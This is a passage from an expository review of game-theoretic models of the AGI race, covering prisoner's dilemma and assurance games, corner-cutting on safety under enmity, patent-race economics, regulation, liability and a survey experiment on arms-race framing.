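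When *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, a player should race only if it expects its rival to race. A government in this position that says it has no choice but to race is predicting that its rival will race. If the prediction is wrong, the government loses a point by racing and may provoke the rival into racing too, in which case both would lose much more. When *q* rises to 0.9, even a player who is certain that the rival is racing does better to stay out, because joining in would make catastrophe nearly certain.

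Two thresholds separate these games. Racing against a restrained rival risks the 6 points of shared restraint for a chance to gain 4 more, so it is a good bet only if *p* is below 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. The LessWrong essay derives the same rule in general form. If winning is better than restraint by *W* and catastrophe is worse than restraint by *D*, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1 per cent if *D* is 99 times *W*.

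Whether to join a rival who is already racing depends on how much danger a second racer adds. With the payoffs in the table, joining is worthwhile if *q* is below (2 + *p*)/3, which is about 0.83 when *p* is 0.5. The table leaves out a fourth game. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.8, a player should race against a restrained rival (8 against 6) but hold back against a racing one (1.6 against 1.2). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each player then wants to convince the other that it will race no matter what.

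Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a similar line for two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. In their model, *A* is the value of developing AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, and *c* the harm to both countries if either accelerates. A country that keeps to its normal programme while the other accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

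(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in an assurance game if *c* is the larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, since its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x* and the prize for coming first rather than second is *A* − *B*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.1, the line is at 3.2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, similarly suggests that risks which accumulate along the way could make cooperation possible.

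In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country's best reply to a rival that accelerates is always to accelerate too, because the full harm *c* occurs as soon as one country accelerates and a second adds nothing to it. They list this assumption among their simplifications. It rules out the situation in the table's last column, so anyone who thinks two reckless programmes are much more dangerous than one should expect more room for restraint than the model allows.

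### When the winner takes everything

Even in a winner-take-all contest, where the loser gets nothing, each player can prefer to hold back if the other does. If the value of losing in the example drops from 2 to 0, defeat is as bad as catastrophe. A player who holds back against a racing rival then gets 0 whether or not catastrophe occurs, while joining the race is worth 5(1 − *q*), so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. But against a rival who holds back, restraint is still worth 6 and racing 10(1 − *p*), so restraint is still better if *p* is above 0.4.

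*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a stronger case that racing is inevitable. Tan models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where the first to deploy gains nearly everything and a failure ruins both. A player who lets the rival go first still suffers if the rival's system fails. The expected loss from ruin is therefore the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the decision, however bad the ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same phrase to the position of Washington and Beijing, and describes the risk of extinction as a mere "cost of doing business".

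The same cancellation occurs in the example if a second racer adds no danger, so that *q* equals *p*. A player facing a racing rival then gets 6(1 − *p*) by racing and 2(1 − *p*) by holding back. Both payoffs contain the factor (1 − *p*), so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. The factor doesn't cancel when the rival holds back, because racing then carries a risk of catastrophe that shared restraint avoids.

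So Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues mostly about when the game starts. As Tan acknowledges, they model a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That may describe two states that have both irrevocably committed to racing. But if each is racing only because it expects the other to, a model that treats the opponent's racing as fixed can't show that they are unable to stop together.

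In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let both states choose whether to race or pause, and find that a joint pause is possible even when the winner takes everything. Pausing is safe in their model, while a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. If the two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology, then by their formulas a joint pause becomes an equilibrium when loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that ratio, both states race. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the ratio reached about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, each state should do what the other does, which makes this an assurance game.

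If one state is ahead, the two thresholds differ. The leader will probably win even if both pause, so it gains little by racing. The state that is behind has more to gain by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues find a range in which the leader would pause out of self-interest while the other tries to overtake it, which they call "subversion". An agreement between unequal powers may therefore have to offer more to the state that is behind.

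Claims about the size of the prize can also change the game. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that when American companies describe AI as a winner-take-all contest, they are heard in China as well as at home. If China's leaders come to believe that second place means permanent subjugation, she writes, the logical responses are to catch up or to stop AI development altogether, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. The worked example shows how the first response could arise. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.6, restraint is stable when winning is worth 10. If both players come to believe that winning is worth 20, racing is worth 10 rather than 6 to a player whose rival holds back, and 4.4 rather than 1 to a player whose rival races. They are now in a prisoner's dilemma, although the technology is no less dangerous than before.

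### When the winner may be the AI

In a classic arms race, one side can always, at least in theory, get ahead and win. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace objected to comparing AI to such a race because "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can make a side lose. She suggests thinking instead of a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint, and he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob, but that extra care is little use if the ice can't hold anyone who sprints.

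Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already put numbers on the difference. Each of two players owns ten units of property and can spend one unit on building. In her arms race, a lone builder takes everything the other has and gains 9 overall, while two builders waste a unit each, so building is better whatever the other does. If building anything destroys everything, nobody has a reason to build. With a 50 per cent chance of destruction, a lone builder can expect to lose 1, two builders lose 6 each, and a player who abstains while the other builds loses 10. Each player then does best to match the other, as in a stag hunt. She notes that a very low chance of destruction would turn this back into the arms race.

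Coordination may be easy when the danger is high enough. Grace compares building an AI that dangerous to eating sand, which nearly everyone avoids without a treaty because it is in almost nobody's interest. Spreading good information might then achieve much of what people expect from treaties. She also points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is well placed to propose a mutual slowdown.

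Grace's friends reply that if others are going to build powerful AI anyway, and there is a small chance that humanity survives, it may matter enormously who controls the result, so racing is worthwhile even at bad odds. Tan's argument is similar and also depends on the others building anyway. Grace answers that foreign values may not be so much worse than local ones, and that safety work also helps rivals, which changes the calculation in models where safety effort is a choice. She claims only that it is far from obvious that racing wins, not that slowing down always does.

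A harder objection to answer is that players act on the danger they believe in. A player who thinks *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.1 expects 9.5 from racing alone, 5.4 from racing together and 1.9 from holding back alone. To this player the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true danger is ten times higher. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, accepts that racing may make the prize unreal, but adds that the game changes only when the players realise this, which takes evidence and persuasion.

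One doubter may be enough to start a race. If the doubter, who believes these low figures, faces a worried rival who thinks that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the doubter races whatever the rival does. The rival knows this and races too, because it values racing at 2.4 and holding back at only 1, although it would gladly have agreed to restraint. If the rival thought that *q* was 0.9, it would stay out and let the doubter race alone, despite the risk to everyone. Grace's argument may therefore be right about the real incentives and still fail to predict what people do. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. leave such differences in belief for future work.

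The leaders of the main American AI companies publicly acknowledge the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman calls it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "probably non-negligible". These statements don't specify how bad they think a disaster would be compared with winning, which matters as much as the probability. Officials who dismiss AGI as a distraction doubt the danger, but they should also doubt the enormous prize, and a small prize gives much less reason to race.

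### Patents, copying and competing firms

Economists were modelling races between firms long before anyone applied the idea to AGI. The obvious example is a patent race, in which the first inventor gets the exclusive right to sell an invention for a number of years and a firm that finishes a week later gets nothing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, place Loury's 1979 model among the early work on how market structure affects the speed of research when each firm decides only once how much to invest.

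In a simple model of a patent race, each of *n* firms has the same constant chance *h* per year of making a discovery. The average wait is then 1/(*nh*) years, and each firm wins with probability 1/*n*. Four firms with *h* = 0.1 take two and a half years on average, half as long as two firms would. A firm that spends more to raise its own *h* brings the discovery forward, but it also takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize. The firm gains a lot from taking that chance, but its customers gain nothing from it because they get the invention whoever wins. Firms can therefore spend more on speed than the speed is worth to anyone else.

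Later models, including those of Harris and Vickers (1985 and 1987), allow firms to watch each other's progress and respond. A firm that is far behind may give up because the leader would speed up if the gap narrowed, and the leader can then slow down. So a patent race may be most intense when the firms are level and ease when one pulls ahead. Firms may also wait, even when only one can win the prize. Tan describes a result by Weeds (2002) in which the technology is so uncertain that both firms delay, like marathon runners who pace each other and put off the sprint.

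Competition between AI developers only partly resembles a patent race. Werner observed in 2024 that companies such as Meta were publishing their methods and releasing their models, and that information leaks easily in the field. How long leads last is an empirical question, but a simple example shows how copying changes the incentive to be first. A product might earn 12 million dollars a month for a sole supplier, or 5 million for each of two suppliers. Under a twenty-year patent, the first firm to develop it earns 2.88 billion dollars and the second earns nothing. If the second firm can instead copy the product in three months, the first earns only 36 million dollars more than the second, all of it in those three months. It would then be foolish for a firm to spend 100 million dollars, or risk a ruinous accident, just to be first.

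A developer that loses this year's contest can compete again next year, provided it hasn't gone bankrupt or lost its customers' trust. Speed still matters, because a firm that stopped altogether would lose one contest after another, and a lead could last if customers found it hard to switch. But when contests repeat and firms can copy each other, a firm gains more from keeping up than from reaching any particular point first. Sometimes the follower even has the advantage, because it can learn from the leader's expensive mistakes. Abraham and colleagues list this second-mover advantage among the possibilities that would change their results.

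Firms might even slow down without being told to. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two competing firms would choose pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities to leave time for safety work. In their model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

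If both firms race instead of pacing (keeping level with safety research), their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Both are better off pacing if the effective risk of disaster exceeds this extra growth. For instance, if safety research moves at half the maximum speed and *α* − *β* is 0.2 a year, both do better by pacing once the risk is above about 10 per cent a year. Whether they actually pace depends on further thresholds. At low risk they can't sustain pacing, at intermediate risk racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk pacing is the only equilibrium, much as in the three columns of the worked example.

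The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits, so the result doesn't require them to be public-spirited, but they would also ignore a disaster that harmed only the public. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

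### Who can enforce restraint

Firms and states can face identical payoffs but have very different prospects, because a government can change the payoffs of every firm under its law. Suppose we add a penalty of 3 for racing to the prisoner's dilemma in the table. Racing alone now brings 5 instead of 8, and racing together brings 1.2 instead of 4.2. Holding back still brings 6 if the rival holds back and 1.6 if the rival races, so it is now the better choice in both cases. Both firms therefore hold back, and each gets 6 instead of 4.2 without incurring the penalty. A chief executive may be right when she tells parliament that her company can't slow down because its competitors won't, but parliament can solve that problem by penalising any firm that races.

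No one can impose such a penalty on two rival great powers because, in the words of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), "international anarchy prevents enforceable agreements". This difference between states and firms is easy to miss when a model simply has "players". Tan, who writes about both nations and firms, proposes to remove the suicide region by making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, or by requiring the winner to share the prize. A court could hold a company liable, at least if the court survived the disaster, but it is hard to see which court could make the US or Chinese government pay. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) also points out that such remedies need an agent with coercive power and that there is no global sovereign.

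Firms and states can also be in different games at the same time. In her TIME essay, Grace writes that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a lot to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. Two companies in one country may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while their country and its rival are in an assurance game. If the government bases its policy on the companies' incentives, it will race where it had good reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that countries guide their firms' choices. Governments could do this by law but may not be doing so now.

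A developer can fairly point out that a national law doesn't bind its competitors abroad, but whether its country should then race depends on the game between the states.

States have some substitutes for a common authority. Each can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to race otherwise. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development leaves states better off in the meantime than an all-out race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a state that cheats in the last round can't be punished later. It also works only if each side can tell whether the other is cheating. Inspection therefore matters more to states than to firms subject to the same law, and an agreement should be easier to keep if states make it early.

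## Game models of safety: when racing makes developers cut corners

In the games above, the danger of racing was fixed, and the players chose only whether to race. A developer that races also has to choose how careful to be. Models that include this choice can show when competition leads developers to take fewer precautions than they would all like, and how much this depends on hostility between them.

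### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind, which others have since extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so if the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

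Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent between the two when

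*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it, and being less careful would only add to the risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 when *e* is 1, 0.4 when *e* is 0.5, and 0.8 when *e* is 0.25. If the leader tried 0.6 with the same lead and *e* at 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

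Armstrong and colleagues give the formula without this algebra. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager derive the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model, in which the follower's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's.

The corner-cutting doesn't change who wins. If both teams chose complete safety, each would score one point less and the leader would still be ahead by 0.2. When *e* is 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, since both teams would prefer an agreement to be careful, but without one the leader has to give up safety to stop the follower from overtaking it.

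### Calling a competitor an enemy

Treating commercial rivalry as military rivalry could do damage by raising enmity (*e*). Suppose two companies in the same country are 0.2 apart and each has an *e* of 0.5. Politicians and investors then persuade both that the other is a mortal enemy whose success would be as bad as a disaster, which raises *e* to 1. With the technology, the lead and the law unchanged, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

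Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that *e* can be high because the rivals are already hostile or because the prize may be so large that losing it would be dangerous. They think the American government would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. But a state developing a slightly better fighter jet has little reason to neglect safety, even against a bitter rival, because it doesn't lose much by coming second. So telling a company that the winner will take everything can raise *e* as much as telling it that its competitor is wicked.

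For a company, *e* also depends on what kind of disaster its managers have in mind. If an accident or losing to a competitor would each bankrupt the company, *e* is close to 1, even if the managers are on excellent terms with the competitor. But if the disaster would kill the managers and their families, losing a market is trivial in comparison and *e* should be close to 0. In this model, commercial rivals who believe that AI could kill everyone have good reason to be careful, unless they come to think of a competitor's success as a catastrophe too.

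In the model, all teams have the same enmity. If they could differ, the *e* in *d*/*e* would be the follower's, since the formula describes when the follower would rather overtake than lose. In this version of the game, the leader's hostility would then do harm only if it made the follower hostile in return, so calling rivals enemies may be most dangerous when they hear it.

### More information and more teams

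Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Since a team can gain at most one point by giving up safety, a large *µ* means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. The following figures come from putting numbers into their formulas.

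| Teams | Enmity *e* | *µ* | Chance of disaster: no information | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would decide the race. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. If every team knows every team's capability, danger arises whenever the top two are close together, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

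More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The last two rows show an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, five teams are slightly safer than two, because a weak team is less likely to win. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that additional competitors make everyone less reckless. Players in that model choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it crosses an unknown threshold. The main danger comes from having a second competitor at all, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are stable. Because the two models disagree, the number of AI developers alone is not a good guide to how careful they will be.

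### Competitive pressure as a slope

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its investment in winning, while its rival's investment stays the same. This slope is flat in a lottery, where effort makes no difference, and nearly flat for someone far ahead or far behind. Between two close rivals it can be very steep, which gives each a strong reason to put everything into speed.

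*Racing to the Precipice* has the steepest possible slope, since the tiniest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a gradual function, in which a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in score)).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the winner is random, and as *m* grows, a small lead matters more. If *m* is 5 and two states have equal scores, one can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 62 per cent by giving up 0.1 of safety. A state that is already a full point ahead would raise its chance only from 99.3 to 99.6 per cent by doing the same, so it has almost no reason to.

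Safety depends on the product of pressure (*m*) and enmity (*e*). With the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, two equally capable states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), again with a maximum of 1. If *m* is 5 and *e* is 0.9, that is 0.44. Doubling *m* halves it to 0.22, and halving *e* as well brings it back to 0.44. States under strong pressure can therefore still choose complete safety if the enmity between them is low enough.

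In this more general model, the earlier warning about information holds only in some cases. If all capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to race, while states that discover they are close cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is decisive, which in one worked example means an *m* above about 6. Otherwise, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress is itself a risk, because a state that believes a small lead will decide the race is more willing to give up safety to get that lead.

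Their historical cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. In the 1950s, for instance, the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, and the United States, believing it was behind, rapidly built its own. This fits the prediction that states take risks when they think they are weak. But the evidence is about how many missiles the United States built, with little on whether it built them carelessly.

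A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, analyses when a developer in a two-player race gains by cutting safety. The developer compares the percentage fall in its own safety with the percentage rise in its chance of winning. Suppose that skipping a test lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 80 to 76 per cent, a relative fall of 5 per cent, and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative rise of 10 per cent. The ratio of the fall to the rise is a half, so if the rival is equally careful, the developer gains by skipping the test only if *e* is above roughly a half.

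The same condition implies that a developer can become less careful because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, even if it bears them hardly any ill will. Suppose *e* is only 0.3, so that the developer would keep the test against an equally careful rival. If it believes that the rival's AI has only a 40 per cent chance of being safe, winning matters more to it, and skipping the test becomes the better choice.

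### Losers who can still cause a disaster

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This may suit a contest that ends with the first success, but not a market in which several companies test and sell similar systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety level count too. Each competitor then benefits less from its own precautions, because the danger also depends on the other's, so it invests less in them. If *e* is 0.9, both sides' precautions count equally, and neither side knows its own capability or the other's, then each chooses a safety level just over half as high as when only the winner's counts.

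The competitor that is behind, the laggard, can be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble on winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

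An invented example shows why. A laggard that waits has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and whoever wins will do so safely. If it deploys now, it runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster and, if it avoids disaster, has a 50 per cent chance of winning. With the payoffs of the earlier model, waiting is worth 1 − 0.9*e* and deploying now is worth 0.8 − 0.4*e*, so it deploys now if *e* is above 0.4. If its technology is so poor that it would have only a 15 per cent chance of winning after deploying now and avoiding disaster, it does so only if *e* is above 0.91. Now suppose the original laggard catches up, so that it has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it waits and a 70 per cent chance if it deploys now and avoids disaster. It then deploys now only if *e* is above about 0.77, so for any enmity between 0.4 and 0.77, catching up makes it wait.

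This seems to contradict the formula *d*/*e*, under which a close race is the most dangerous. The results differ because in *Racing to the Precipice* a follower who loses never deploys anything, so a large lead protects everyone, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a developer that has fallen behind can still deploy and cause a disaster. A government that wants to make its country safer by extending its lead should therefore consider whether the other side would give up or take more risks.

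### When safer technology makes developers bolder

Making a technology safer doesn't always make a race safer by the same amount. Suppose two companies each accept a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. Researchers then discover a technique that halves this chance at any given speed. The companies could keep their speed and run a 1 per cent risk, or go faster until the risk is 2 per cent again, which economists call risk compensation. If one goes faster, the other may have to follow.

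Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents an interactive model of this effect, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. How much of the benefit is lost depends on the trade-off between speed and safety. If companies are already going as fast as is practical, they can't respond to the breakthrough by speeding up, so the technology becomes safer. Small improvements therefore help most reliably when companies are reckless. If companies are holding back out of caution, a small improvement may tempt them to speed up, and only a large one is sure to help.

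*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that risk compensation can even reverse the benefit, so that better safety techniques lead to more danger. Modeling Cooperation also finds such cases, but thinks they depend on restrictive assumptions and are highly unlikely to occur in practice. So safety research is probably still worth doing during a race, though developers may offset some of the safety it adds by taking more risks.

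### When regulating a race helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a regulator should intervene. In their model, pairs of developers race through a number of steps towards a large final prize, and over time developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance one step per round. Unsafe developers advance faster but risk a setback that loses them everything they have earned. A third kind starts safe, then copies what its opponent did in the previous round.

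If the prize is close and large, the result depends on how much speed unsafe developers gain and how likely a setback is. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as fast, but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a setback. Developers as a group are then better off being unsafe if 1.5(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below a third.

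An individual developer has a further reason to be unsafe, since it can take the whole prize from a safe opponent instead of sharing it. Against an unsafe opponent, an unsafe developer shares the prize, while a safe one gets nothing. The unsafe developer is also faster in both cases. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent, being unsafe is the better strategy on average until *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 per cent.

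Regulation therefore helps when *p* is between about 33 and 78 per cent, because developers would be better off if they all acted safely, but they drift into acting unsafely. Above 78 per cent they act safely anyway, so a rule changes little. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues find that a safety rule does harm by delaying benefits that are worth the risk. If the prize is very distant, developers care more about what they earn at each step. Safe strategies then tend to win out, and in some conditions society would gain if developers took more risks.

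The lower threshold depends on whose welfare counts. In the model, welfare is the average payoff of the developers. By that measure, a regulator should leave unsafe developers alone when *p* is 30 per cent, because 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05, slightly more than 1. That may be a reasonable gamble for an investor who risks only their own money. Han and colleagues find much the same results if a setback also harms other developers in the race, but they don't count people outside it. If an accident could hurt those people too, a regulator would have reason to step in at a much lower risk. The thresholds are more useful as a reason to find out how large the risk is and how near the prize is than as a guide to when to leave an industry alone.

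### Does safety cost speed?

These models assume that a developer can go faster by being less safe, and later work often does too. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses for its experiments, the rules move a company forward 1.5 units for an unsafe choice and 1 unit for a safe one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models largely concentrate on arms races and winner-takes-all contests. It argues that AI development need not follow that pattern where institutions and markets favour cooperation, for example through shared safety benchmarks or agreements to share extraordinary profits.

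The assumption is partly a matter of definition. Dafoe suggests treating safety in these models as what remains after setting aside every precaution that also improves performance. Safety defined this way always requires some sacrifice, because precautions that require none are excluded. But the definition doesn't establish how large the remainder is. It could be most of what a safety team does, or a few burdensome precautions at the end. Anyone who uses these models to show that a fast developer must be careless first has to estimate the size of that remainder.

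These results depend on how much safety reduces performance. Suppose that complete safety lowers a team's score by *k* points instead of 1. The follower then has to set its safety below *s* − *d*/*k* to overtake, and the leader's safety level becomes *d*/(*k* × *e*). With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 if *k* is 1, 0.8 if *k* is 0.5, and complete if *k* is 0.4 or less. If more safety always improves performance, *k* is negative and both teams choose complete safety, however hostile they are to each other.

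More plausibly, skipping precautions helps a developer only up to a point. A company that does no testing at all will sell a product that keeps breaking down. Suppose that going below a safety level of 0.3 brings no further gain in score. The follower then has no reason to go below 0.3, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.3 + *d*. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.5 instead of 0.2. A regulator can achieve the same by forbidding anyone to go below 0.3. A minimum standard can make the leader safer than the standard requires, because it limits how far the follower can cut safety to catch up.

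Courts could change the payoffs instead. Suppose a team that causes a disaster has to pay damages of 0.5 to people outside the race. The follower then subtracts the expected damages from the value of overtaking, and is indifferent when

(*s* − *d*) − 0.5(1 − *s* + *d*) = *s*(1 − *e*).

The table gives the leader's safety level under each of these changes when its lead is 0.2.

| | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
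|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Safety costs half as much speed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Nobody gains by going below 0.3, or the law forbids it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Damages of 0.5 for causing a disaster | 0.53 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three changes help most where the original model is bleak, though none brings complete safety between the worst enemies. They are also much easier to make among companies than among rival states. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and treats this race to the bottom as a collective action problem. On that view, firms can keep competing, but the conditions under which they compete need to change.

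Buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. A hospital that can compare the error rates of two diagnostic systems may pay more for the better one, which lowers *k* for both suppliers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models developers and users in a market where news reports can ruin an unsafe developer's reputation. The reports can make safe products profitable without government oversight, but not if they are too unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much. Buyers may also not care enough about safety. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, about 2 per cent of its customers bought them.

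Penalties for unsafe work require someone who can detect it. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* considers an outside auditor that certifies developers as safe and penalises those that fail. The developers might agree to this, because in a prisoner's dilemma each wants a guarantee that the others won't take advantage of its caution. Unlike a lawsuit, an audit takes place before an accident. This matters because damages don't deter a company that would be bankrupt after the disaster and couldn't pay them. Compulsory insurance could solve this if the premium rose with the danger, because the company would pay for its risk in advance. However, insurance could not cover a disaster that destroyed the insurer as well.

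Market rewards also favour some precautions over others. A chatbot that insults customers loses them, so its maker will fix it unprompted. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post, argues that an employee who does such commercially useful safety work adds almost nothing, because the company would have had someone do it anyway. The precautions that need outside support are those that protect people other than the developer and its customers, such as measures to stop criminals from using a stolen model. Buyers have little reason to pay for these precautions, and the assumption that safety work slows developers down may be close to the truth for them.

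## Experiments, opinion surveys and role-played crises

The players in a game model know the payoffs and always take the better option. People may misjudge a danger or copy a rival without calculating, so researchers have also put volunteers into simulated races to see what they do. Other studies test whether messages about a race change what people want from their government.

### An article about an arms race

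Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a short news article could change Americans' views on an arms race with China. They surveyed 2,000 people between 6 and 14 June 2018. Everyone first read that analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", with both countries spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group then went straight to the questions, while the others each read one of three articles. The nationalist article called on the US to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The other two warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

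Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. The nationalist and Hawking articles made no detectable difference, but the Musk article lowered support for military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's web version, puts the fall at 27 per cent without explaining what it is a percentage of. Zhang and Dafoe call the effect slight in their summary, so the figure may mean a shift of 0.27 on the answer scale rather than 27 people in every 100 changing their minds.

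This experiment can't show how the phrase "arms race" affects people, because the control group read it too. The nationalist article may have had no effect because its readers had just learned that China was spending billions on AI weapons. To measure the effect of the phrase, researchers would have to describe the same spending to some people as an arms race and to others in neutral words.

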